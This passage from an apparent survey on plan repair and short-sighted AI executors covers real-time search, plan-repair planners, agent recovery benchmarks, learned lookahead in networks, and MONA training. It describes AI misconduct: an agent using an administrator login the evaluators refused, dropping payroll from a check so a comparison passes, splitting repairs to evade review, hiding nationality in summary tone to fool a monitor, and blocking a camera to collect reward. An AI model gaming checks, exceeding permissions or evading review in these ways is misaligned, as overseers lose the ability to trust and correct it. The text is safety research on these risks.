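If the executor looks three steps ahead, it can find both "request access, wait for approval, copy" and "log in as administrator, grant access, copy". Both sequences put the data on the new server at the third step, so no limit on the number of steps will allow the request and exclude the login. Short foresight can even favor the login, because the executor doesn't look far enough ahead to see the harm that the evaluators worried about, such as somebody misusing an open administrator session the next day.

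### Stored estimates in place of foresight

An executor with a reliable estimate of how far each state is from the goal can manage with very little lookahead, just as a chess player who can recognize a good position doesn't need to calculate every line to the end of the game. In *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1988), Korf developed a family of programs that work this way. They plan a few moves ahead, make one move, and plan again.

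In its simplest form, the program calculates a total for each neighboring state by adding the distance to that state and a stored estimate of the distance remaining from there. It replaces the estimate for its current state, then moves to the neighbor with the lowest total. The learning version uses that lowest total as the new estimate.

Suppose a robot stands in the middle room of three in a row. The exit is beyond the right room, and the left room is a dead end. The robot's stored estimates wrongly put the exit 1 move from the left room and 4 moves from the right room.

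| Robot's position | Cost of going left | Cost of going right | New estimate for this room | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 | Left |
| Left | No door | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | Right |
| Middle | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 | Left |
| Left | No door | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | Right |
| Middle | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | Right |

The robot then leaves through the exit. It has taken six moves when two would have been enough, but it never had to look more than one move ahead. If it had been unable to change its estimates, it would have gone back and forth between the left and middle rooms forever.

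Korf proved that this always works if the number of states is finite, every move has a positive cost, all the estimates are finite, and the goal can be reached from every state. As in the example, the proof shows that each trip round a loop raises the lowest estimate on it, so leaving the loop eventually looks better than staying in it. This holds for any amount of lookahead. *Real-Time Search in Nondeterministic Domains* (Koenig and Simmons, 1995) extends the method to actions with uncertain results and analyzes its worst-case performance.

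The learning version also improves with practice. If its first estimates are never too high and it breaks ties at random, repeated attempts eventually make the estimates exact along every best route to the goal. It can then follow a best route by looking one move ahead, choosing as well on those routes as a planner that works out the whole path, though an observer who tested only its lookahead would conclude that it hardly plans at all.

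Korf's experiments with sliding-tile puzzles show that a program can reach a distant goal while looking only a short way ahead. On the 15-tile puzzle, a program that looked 22 moves ahead found solutions averaging 106 moves, about twice the shortest possible. On the 24-tile puzzle, looking 25 moves ahead gave solutions of about 400 moves, where the best probably take about 100. No one had previously reported solving the larger puzzle with search guided by estimates. The solutions were inefficient, and *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (2009) likewise warns that solutions can be poor when a program plans only a few actions at a time. However, a program that takes an inefficient route can still reach its goal, even if the goal is the wrong one.

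The experiments also show that limiting a program's computing time only loosely limits how far ahead it can look. On a puzzle with a much larger board, a program allowed to examine 100,000 positions per move could look 10 moves ahead by brute force, or 50 if it used its estimates to discard positions that could not beat the best one found so far.

The database agent's estimates might come from its earlier moves. If logging in as administrator has several times led quickly to a finished job, the state "logged in as administrator" gets a low estimate. The agent will then enter that state after looking one step ahead, without having to work out what it will do with the account. For the limit on foresight to work, the company would have to inspect the estimates or erase them between jobs, but an agent without them may wander like the robot that couldn't update its estimates.

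The theorem on universal plans implies that no compact and fast table of this kind can guide the agent correctly through every large domain. Korf's guarantee also fails if some moves lead to states from which the goal can't be reached, and a database agent can make such moves by deleting data. A short-sighted executor discovers a bad state by entering it. This is tolerable when the state is a room in a building, but not when the agent has deleted the only good copy of the data.

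### Short repairs that add up

Korf's puzzle programs also show a problem with any rule that limits each repair separately. A route of 60 commands can be split into twenty pieces of three commands each. If the executor may start a new repair whenever it finishes the last one, a cap of three steps per repair limits how far ahead it must justify its steps, but not where it can end up. De Haan and colleagues instead study a cap on the total number of added steps.

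Each repair can look harmless on its own. Suppose the company permits the database agent to leave out any table that causes an error, which is sensible for a table of temporary files. The copying tool can't read payroll, so the agent leaves payroll out of the copy, and step four succeeds. In step five, the comparison fails because payroll is missing from the new server. The agent uses the same repair to leave payroll out of the comparison, which then passes. Step six points the company's software at a server without any payroll data.

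Each repair took one step, and only one kind of fix was available. An agent that looked only one step ahead could have made both repairs without planning to get rid of payroll. The second repair removed the check that would have revealed the damage from the first. This is a small example of the trouble with repairing a plan partway through, since each omission changes what the later approved steps do.

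An executor with an aim of its own could produce the same pattern deliberately. If the company reviews only repairs of more than three commands, the executor can split a longer plan into repairs of three or fewer. Each repair will also look stable if the company compares the result with the plan just before it, which already contains the earlier changes.

The company can defend against both by measuring every repair against the plan the evaluators first approved and by limiting the total number of changes across the whole move. With a limit of three added or altered steps, the agent could still omit payroll twice, so the rule also needs to protect some steps from any change. The comparison in step five is an obvious candidate, and the agent may repeat it but not change what it compares.

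### What a narrow list costs

Every limit on repair leaves some failures unrepaired. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a way to count them. The law concerns a controller that must choose a response to each disturbance. In its simplest form, it assumes that no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

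Suppose that twelve failures can interrupt the database move, the executor has three responses, and each response can produce a given outcome for at most one failure. At least four different outcomes must then occur across the twelve failures. The company wants only one of them, a finished move with matching copies, so the executor can repair at most three failures and leaves at least nine unrepaired. Greater intelligence would not help, because the limit comes from which outcome each response produces for each failure, not from how the executor chooses a response.

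In practice the loss is usually smaller, because one response often works for several failures. Waiting an hour and retrying might fix a busy server, a dropped connection, a temporary lock or a permission that has not yet taken effect. If each of the three responses covers four failures, with no overlap, together they cover all twelve. A response can also consist of several commands. By the count used earlier, three commands with fixed effects allow up to 15 different results besides doing nothing, so a short list of commands may produce more varied results than its length suggests.

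This gives the company a reason to choose broad fixes for its list, but broad fixes can be dangerous. The administrator account is the broadest, since it would probably deal with most of the twelve failures by itself. Ashby's law covers only whether the executor gets the wanted outcome, but the evaluators also care how it gets there.

Messaging an engineer is also a broad response, but a safer one. Whatever the failure, an engineer learns about the problem and the agent stops. The engineer must then supply the variety needed to finish the move, and can ask the payroll owner or go back to the evaluators with a proposal to use the administrator account. If all twelve failures are equally common and the agent can repair only three, it will call the engineer in three cases out of four, and staff will be unable to save their work until somebody answers.

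## Experiments that compare repairing with planning afresh

The theorems describe the hardest cases, so on ordinary problems repair might still be much easier than planning, or take a different skill. Researchers have timed planning programs on both, and more recently have scored language-model agents on the same tasks with and without failures.

### Planners that start from an old plan

Besides proving theorems, Nebel and Koehler tested two programs that adapt old plans, SPA and MRL. One task was to build a stack of eight blocks by adapting a stored plan for a stack of another size. When all the blocks began on the table in both problems, SPA never took longer to adapt the old plan than to make a new one. When some blocks began on top of others, the savings became unpredictable, and adapting a plan sometimes took more than five times as long as planning afresh.

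Some of this time went into matching, or working out which block in the new problem corresponds to which block in the old plan. SPA's matching time grew exponentially with the number of blocks. For MRL, adapting a plan always took longer than planning when the task was stacking blocks, but it saved time when the task was managing email, where there are fewer objects and a message can't be confused with a mailbox. An executor in the middle of a plan mostly avoids this work. The database agent, for example, doesn't have to work out which server is the new one.

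Both programs need a planner to repair plans. SPA searches a tree of unfinished plans. It starts at the top with an empty plan and adds steps when planning afresh, but starts partway down with the old plan when repairing, and may then remove steps as well as add them. MRL uses a planner to fill the gaps in an old plan.

The measured benefit of repair also depends on the planner it is compared with. Earlier tests of a system called PRIAR found that repair saved a lot of time on large problems. But Nebel and Koehler point out that as problems grew, PRIAR's running time rose much faster when it planned from scratch than when it repaired, so a better planner would have reduced the savings.

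Fox and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for repair in 2006, after adding it to a planner called LPG. The repaired plans were closer to the old plans than new ones were, and quicker to find. Their tests changed the problem before execution began. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) extended the comparison to failures partway through a plan. They used three standard domains: filling factory orders (Openstacks), collecting data with Mars rovers (Rovers) and pointing satellites at targets (Satellite). LPG was clearly faster at repair on Openstacks. On 17 of the 20 Rovers problems, it took an average of 0.02 seconds whether repairing or planning afresh, too short a time to reveal a difference.

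Goldman and his coauthors also built SHOPFixer, which repairs plans made by the hierarchical planner SHOP3. A hierarchical planner uses prewritten methods to split a large task into smaller ones until only single actions remain. SHOPFixer finds the smallest branch of this breakdown that contains the failure and restarts SHOP3's search there. In the database move, steps four and five might both belong to a task called "transfer the data". SHOPFixer would then try other methods for that task before revising the plan for the whole move. Repairing plans this way took substantially less time than planning afresh, but SHOP3 still did the searching.

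Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, turn repair into an ordinary planning problem. Each action added to the old plan or dropped from it counts as one change, so any planner that minimises the total finds the repair closest to the old plan. In one experiment, they took 106 problems from the 2018 planning competition, changed each starting state by carrying out one, two or five random actions, and limited each attempt to half an hour. The table shows how many of the 106 problems were solved by a basic search method with no estimate of the distance to the goal, and by Delfi, which won the competition.

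| Random actions | Basic search, planning afresh | Basic search, repairing | Delfi, planning afresh | Delfi, repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 83 |
| 2 | 62 | 65 | 82 | 75 |
| 5 | 59 | 53 | 79 | 71 |

The old plan helped the basic method when little had changed, but it gave Delfi almost no advantage even then. Results also varied widely between domains, which can't be seen from the totals. Delfi solved 39 of 48 problems by planning afresh in both the Agricola and Data-Net domains, but by repair it solved only 13 in Agricola and all 48 in Data-Net.

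Repair usually kept the plan recognizable, as the evaluators would want. On the Agricola problems that Delfi solved both ways, repaired plans differed from the old ones by an average of 5 actions, and plans made afresh by 28. But with a faster planner that accepts imperfect solutions, repair sometimes changed the plan more than planning afresh did. In one domain with very long plans, that planner's repairs differed from the old plans by an average of 1,028 actions, compared with 683 for plans made afresh.

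All these experiments measure how much an old plan helps a planner. None includes a repair program without a planner, so they can't show whether something simpler would be enough. They do show that people who want a program to repair many kinds of failure tend to start with a planner, which gives the third step of the argument some practical support.

### Disagreement about what counts as a repair

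*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tested SHOPFixer against two other hierarchical repair programs, IPyHOPPER and Rewrite. It used the same three domains and ran each problem fifty times, with one random disturbance per run. On Satellite, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every plan, while Rewrite repaired 60 to 85 percent.

On Satellite, Rewrite correctly proved that no repair existed under its own definition of repair; it did not run out of time. In one run, an instrument lost its calibration just after the satellite had calibrated it. The obvious remedy is to calibrate it again, but Rewrite requires the entire run, from the first action to the last, to be a plan that the methods could have produced, and the methods for this domain always put an observation between one calibration and the next. The other two programs treat the preparation as failed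 and start it again.

A company whose evaluators had approved the methods might prefer Rewrite's strictness, because the evaluators would also have approved the pattern of every complete run. All three programs take their new steps from the methods, so none would log in as administrator unless a method included that step. But SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER may follow half of one method with the whole of another, a combination that perhaps nobody has considered.

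IPyHOPPER also bears on the claim that repair requires a planner's world model. It has no internal description of what actions do, and gets its predictions from an external simulator. The search and the world model can therefore be separate components, and a company could give its executor a simulator that covers only the commands the executor is allowed to use. IPyHOPPER still needs a good search method. On the last of the Rovers problems, it repaired 36 percent of the plans, while SHOPFixer repaired all of them. When IPyHOPPER reaches a dead end, it undoes its most recent choice even if that choice was irrelevant, whereas SHOPFixer can jump back to an earlier choice that contributed to the dead end.

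### Language-model agents whose tools fail

Language-model agents offer a better test of whether repairing plans and planning afresh are separate abilities, because the same agent can attempt a task both with and without a failure.

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by the agent developer Letta, describes an early test. A weak model attempted tasks in a computer terminal, and stronger models took over the ones it failed. The stronger models completed 11.2 percent of these tasks on average, compared with 26.3 percent when they started tasks afresh. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on fresh tasks and third at recovery, while GPT-5 ranked first at recovery despite completing only 20.2 percent of the fresh tasks.

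Part of the overall drop may come from the choice of tasks, because a task that defeats one model is likely to be hard for others. But the models also did worse when they received more information about the failed attempt. The files it left behind lowered their scores, and a summary of what the weak model had done lowered them further. The full record lowered them most, and a planner starting afresh has no such record to mislead it.

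Those scores are now out of date. As of October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists three models above 85 percent on a later version of the fresh terminal tasks, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6 percent.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine more recent models, though not those at the top of that list. Each of their 400 tasks requires a chain of tools, for example to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. In the disrupted runs, a tool returns either an error message or a wrong result in the correct format, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault occurs once or is permanent. Depending on the case, the agent should retry, switch to another tool or, if there is no other route, stop properly. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the models, averaged over the four kinds of failure.

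| Model | No failures | With failures | With failures and a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 26.4 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 31.2 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 16.6 | 22.1 |

The two models that perform worst without failures also perform worst with them, but the ranking of the other four almost reverses. Zhu and colleagues also found that the success rate under failures improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than the success rate without them, and they conclude that replanning is a separate bottleneck.

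The last column makes that conclusion less certain. A warning that tools may fail nearly doubled Claude Sonnet's success rate and moved Gemini from third place to first. When a tool gave a wrong result once, Gemini succeeded in 7 percent of runs without the warning and 43 percent with it. The models had probably been accepting bad results and continuing, since a warning is unlikely to give a model a new ability to search. If so, much of what looked like poor replanning was a failure to detect that replanning was needed.

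*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separated the two abilities more strictly. It ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, and measured how often the agent recovered on tasks it could otherwise do. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5 percent of the normal runs and recovered in 46.7 percent of the matching runs with a fault. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, showed the same kind of gap.

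In the main experiment, a server carried out the agent's command but the confirmation got lost. An agent that retries after this may charge a customer twice. Searching over plans cannot reveal whether the charge went through, so the agent has to check or make sure that repeating the command does no harm. When the agents simply retried, they produced duplicate effects in 53 percent of all runs.

In three of the twelve test tasks, each command could carry a key that let the server recognize a repeat and ignore it. With these keys, recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent on subscription renewals and from 65 to 100 percent on wire transfers. Recovery improved because the server made it safe to retry, which is the least demanding kind of repair, and not because the models planned better. This is evidence against the claim that a useful executor must be a planner, but it covers only failures for which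 somebody had prepared the server. The overall gain, from 43 to 53 percent, could have been chance.

### Scores that mislead

Some measures of recovery make it look closer to ordinary competence than it is. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports on two agents that completed 38 and 36 percent of their tasks and recovered from 36 and 31 percent of their departures from a human's route. The two measures partly count the same events, because an agent that leaves the human's route and still finishes the task has usually recovered on the way.

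The same problem affects a finding in Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover*. Across 1,805 runs by eight models, successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71, and the successful runs recovered from 95 percent of theirs. The recovery rate is less informative than the similar error counts, because a run that never recovers from a serious error can't succeed.

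Final success rates can also hide poor repair. In *ParaRecover* (2026), every model completed more than 89 percent of its tasks, but the models' average scores for handling errors were below 70 out of 100. Low scores were most common for replanning. An agent that makes several bad repairs before finding a good one may do no harm in a test, but on a live database each bad repair changes data.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that rankings can mislead in another way. A test that records only which of several recovery actions works best can fail to distinguish an agent that nearly always recovers from one that hardly ever does. Suppose one agent has two repairs that succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time, and another has two that succeed 20 and 10 percent of the time. If each agent tries both of its repairs once, the chance that only the better one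 works is 0.18 for both agents (0.9 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.9). The chance that only the worse one works is 0.08 for both, so the chance of a tie is also the same. The two agents remain equally likely to produce any given set of results however many trials there are.

### Repairing the cause of a failure

If repair requires rereading everything the agent has done, it may take at least as much computation as planning again. To avoid this, Song and Cai (2026), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, represent a failed run as a graph in which later decisions depend on earlier ones. Their program, ReCore, estimates how errors spread through the graph and selects a small connected group of decisions whose correction would stop most of the spread. A language model is then given only that group to repair. On artificial graphs and on a benchmark for tracing failures to their causes, this worked as well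 as giving the model the full record and used up to 7.4 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per successful repair.

In the earlier payroll example, leaving payroll out of the comparison removed only the symptom. An agent that traced the failed comparison back would find its own omission in step four.

ReCore reduces how much the executor has to read, but a general language model still diagnoses the problem and writes the repair. The smaller excerpt may also leave out the evaluators' reason for refusing the administrator account.

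### Weak planners and weak executors

If every useful executor had to be a good planner, pairing a strong planner with a weak executor should work badly. *PEAR* (2025) tested different pairs of models in the two roles, and most scored about 65 percent or more on its measure of usefulness. The strong Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor scored about 50 percent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the score was only about 30 percent, even with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor.

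These models are now old. An executor able to repair any plan could rescue a worthless one, but in these tests a better executor did not rescue a bad plan. It may have lacked the ability, or its role may have been to carry out the plan and not to question it. The scores are not enough to tell which.

The best planner is not necessarily the best executor. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares every pairing of GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner and executor on web tasks. Pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles, possibly because carrying out a plan on a website takes skills that have little to do with planning, such as finding the right button.

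An executor can also fail by following its plan too faithfully. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes some agents that depart from a good plan and others that follow a plan that doesn't suit the task. In the proposed remedy, the model declares which of four kinds of plan it will use, and an ordinary program passes the task to an executor designed for that kind. This closed much of the gap between what the agents declared and what they did, though the models often chose the wrong kind of plan. A fixed program outside the model can therefore help keep an executor to its plan.

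These results suggest that an executor can be a weaker planner than its partner and still be useful, though with some loss of performance. They don't show how much of that loss comes from failed repairs and how much from ordinary slips. To find out, researchers would have to give executors of different strengths the same approved plans, failures and permitted fixes.

### One model in both roles

Developers often use the same general model as planner and executor, with different prompts. The executor then has whatever planning ability the planner has, so the fourth step of the argument, that the executor is a full planner, is nearly true by construction. Strictly speaking, though, no model in the table above comes close to being a full planner, since even the best failed almost a quarter of the tasks when every tool worked.

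This doesn't support the third step, because making repairs didn't require such a capable executor. It was that capable because the developers chose a convenient model. They could choose a smaller one and accept some loss of performance, so the fourth step can be true of most present systems without being true of every useful one.

The company in the database example should still take it seriously if its own agent is such a system, because a model that proposed the administrator login as planner can propose it again as executor. A low recovery score would not be much reassurance either, since a model that scores low may still be able to work around obstacles. Claude Sonnet succeeded in only 22 percent of the disrupted runs, but a warning in the prompt raised that to 42 percent, and an error message during the database move might have a similar effect.

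### What a correlation would show

If researchers tested a hundred models and found that good planners were nearly always good at repair, they could use one skill to predict the other, but they would not have shown that the models use the same internal mechanisms for both. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, larger models with more training tend to be better at most tasks, including tasks that have little in common.

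A weak correlation would not show that planning and repair use separate processes either. To recover, an agent must notice a failure and find a way around it. Suppose model A notices 40 percent of failures and finds a way around 90 percent of those, while model B notices 80 percent and finds a way around 60 percent. Model A then recovers from 36 percent of failures and model B from 48 percent, although model A is the better planner. Each model might still use the same process to make a new plan and to repair an old one. Small differences between models could also weaken the correlation. The four best models in the table are within about seven points of one another when nothing fails, so their order there could easily change in another test.

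Researchers could remove some of these complications by telling every model exactly what had failed, so that only the search for a remedy remained. Or they could train a model only on making new plans and check whether it also got better at repair. If it did, the improvement might still come from better knowledge of the tools, which helps with both tasks whether or not the model searches. Disabling the part of a network that works out future steps and checking whether repair gets worse would give more direct evidence, but researchers would first have to find such a part.

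## Studies of trained networks: whether step-by-step executors look ahead

Researchers have found that a few networks, most of which play games, contain parts that work out future steps. These networks output one move at a time, and nobody built a planner into them. The findings matter for the proposal to let an executor look only a few steps ahead, because a designer who adopts it must be able to set, or at least measure, how far ahead the executor looks.

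### Routes inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has no separate model of the game and no search program, but it processes each board three times before moving and carries a memory from one turn to the next.

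The researchers used linear probes to look for plans. A probe is a very simple program that predicts one fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and output. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's own steps. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, which left it little capacity to solve the puzzle itself, and it did far better than a probe given the board instead of the activations. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets, and the network's plan covered the rest of the game.

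As the network processed the board, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network laid out a short route and replaced it with a longer one when the short one turned out to be blocked. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five turns. The researchers also give examples of the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which is close to plan repair.

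Changing the player's plan also changed its behavior. In 200 specially designed levels, the player could take a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. The researchers added the pattern for "never step here" to the activations along the short path, and a pattern for the right first step to the start of the long path. The player then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer (stage of processing) they altered. It did so in about 30 percent of attempts when they added random patterns of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 percent of attempts.

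Researchers can use probes to detect only what they choose to test for, and the evidence that the network weighs one route against another comes mostly from individual examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of network without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, and they found that in 59 of them high numbers mark squares on a planned path. Some of these grids predict moves up to ten steps ahead, and others predict later moves until the end of the game. When the researchers erased what the 59 grids carried over from one turn to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37.

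They also worked out part of how the network makes its plans. The connections between the grids extend a path by one square in the direction of travel, so they encode how a move changes a position, which is part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps until another route takes over. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, but when the researchers extended its reach by making the connections between the grids 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40×40 level.

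The theorems about world models do not show whether a capable agent searches. This Sokoban network has learned both part of a world model and a way of searching with it, probably because doing well at Sokoban requires thinking ahead. An executor that only handles full disks and dropped connections has much less need to think ahead. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

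### Lookahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network proposes a move after a single pass through 15 layers. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

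Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly different board that required a different move. Then they copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If this changed the network's preference, the square carried information the network needed.

One such square was where the player's second move landed, after the opponent's reply. Patching it in a middle layer made the correct first move less likely, on average by enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. The largest effect from any unrelated square would turn 50 percent into about 37 percent. A probe could also predict the player's second move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

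Jenner and colleagues had selected puzzles that seemed to require lookahead, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The study therefore shows that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined longer lines of play. The network held some information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although probes could read it only poorly. The network also represented alternative lines of play, and when Cruz corrupted the squares that mattered to one line, it often switched to another.

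A network's moves also don't always show how far ahead it has looked. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer of Leela's network would have chosen. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. Lookahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the later layers shifted towards safe play, and 87 percent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network recovered the solution in 71.7 percent of them.

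Judging this network only by its moves would have underestimated its foresight, and the same could happen with the database agent. Training might have given the agent a preference for cautious commands, so that in tests it always asks the payroll owner for access even though it works out the administrator login every time. Its restraint would then depend on that preference, and a test that recorded only its commands couldn't distinguish it from an agent that never worked out the login.

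### Rhymes chosen before the line

Many software agents are language models, which write one token at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by having it complete rhyming couplets. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". A second network translated the model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

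Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when the researchers made the change at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word whose feature they had added 70 percent of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

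Reading a future word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future outputs, but the task requires no planning. They therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

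The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 met both conditions in simple sentences. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant", which led it to continue with "an" rather than "a". Planning several tokens ahead was rare. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could switch the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words the models wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did.

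Other 2026 studies differ on how common rhyme planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in at most 63 percent of attempts. The others, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

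Jacopin tried a similar replacement in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where the Anthropic finding applies, but does not claim to refute it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. A network may represent the sound a line of verse must end with without having chosen the word, just as an executor may have the goal of getting the data to the new server without having worked out the commands.

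Larger models generally show more planning in these studies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) reports that the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 also planned "rabbit" in advance. In this method, one copy of the model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and both learn to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions sometimes include invented details. Each is also hundreds of tokens long, so Anthropic considered it impractical at the time to apply the method to every token of a long transcript.

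The kind of training may also affect whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict existing text always receives the correct earlier words, so failing to prepare for a later word does little harm to its performance. The same failure does more harm when a model learns from the results of its own actions, so this kind of training may encourage planning more strongly. Agents trained to finish long tasks learn this way.

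### Training an agent to be short-sighted

If rewards for distant results encourage planning, developers could stop giving them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces those later rewards with the approval of an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be:

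ordinary credit = r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA credit = r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s. The approval plays the same role as the stored estimates that guide a short-sighted puzzle program, but it comes from the overseer's judgment rather than from the program's experience.

The method is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps, even when the overseer wouldn't recognize it as cheating. Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings. In the first two, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and each task had two steps.

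In one experiment, the agent wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were correct, however easy, and for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests and then poor programs. Agents trained with MONA earned less of this reward, but their programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality 100 percent. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" but that an English applicant with identical finances had "very little disposable income".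 A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect their performance.

The last setting was a simple grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gained one point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to value rewards many steps away learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but agents trained with MONA did not. Between these extremes, a longer horizon made cheating more likely but also tended to improve performance. Agents trained with unreliable approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though the researchers could still find one that didn't lead to cheating.

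MONA would help prevent the repairs that lost the payroll data. Suppose developers reward the database agent for finished moves. The agent can finish a move by leaving payroll out of the copy and then out of the comparison, so ordinary training rewards both omissions. Under MONA, the first omission gets only its immediate reward and whatever approval the overseer gives. An overseer who knows that the company needs its payroll would not approve it.

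### The overseer's foresight

This overseer has to see why a missing table matters before anything goes wrong. Critics can fairly object that MONA takes foresight away from the agent only by requiring it of the overseer. If the overseer can't see the value of an action, the agent doesn't learn it, however good it is. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players at first but later proved brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes could do only limited harm.

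Their answer to the objection is that judging a plan is usually easier than making one, and that rough approval worked in their tests. The overseer could also spend weeks on each approval or commission a team of researchers, since approval happens during training. The extra time and help are less useful for repairs, because the failures that matter most are the ones nobody listed. The overseer can't have approved a repair for a failure that never came up in training, so if one happens on the night of the move, the agent has to generalize from the repairs the overseer did approve.

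An overseer who bases approval on observed results does not have to predict them, but the cheating comes back. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the agent finish each task in the loan setting and based approval on the outcome, the agent began hiding nationality again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that basing approval more and more on outcomes eventually recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

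MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step either. Each step therefore has to be too small to do unacceptable harm, and running a script would be much too large a step for the database agent. The agent also still has an incentive to make its next action look better to the overseer than it is.

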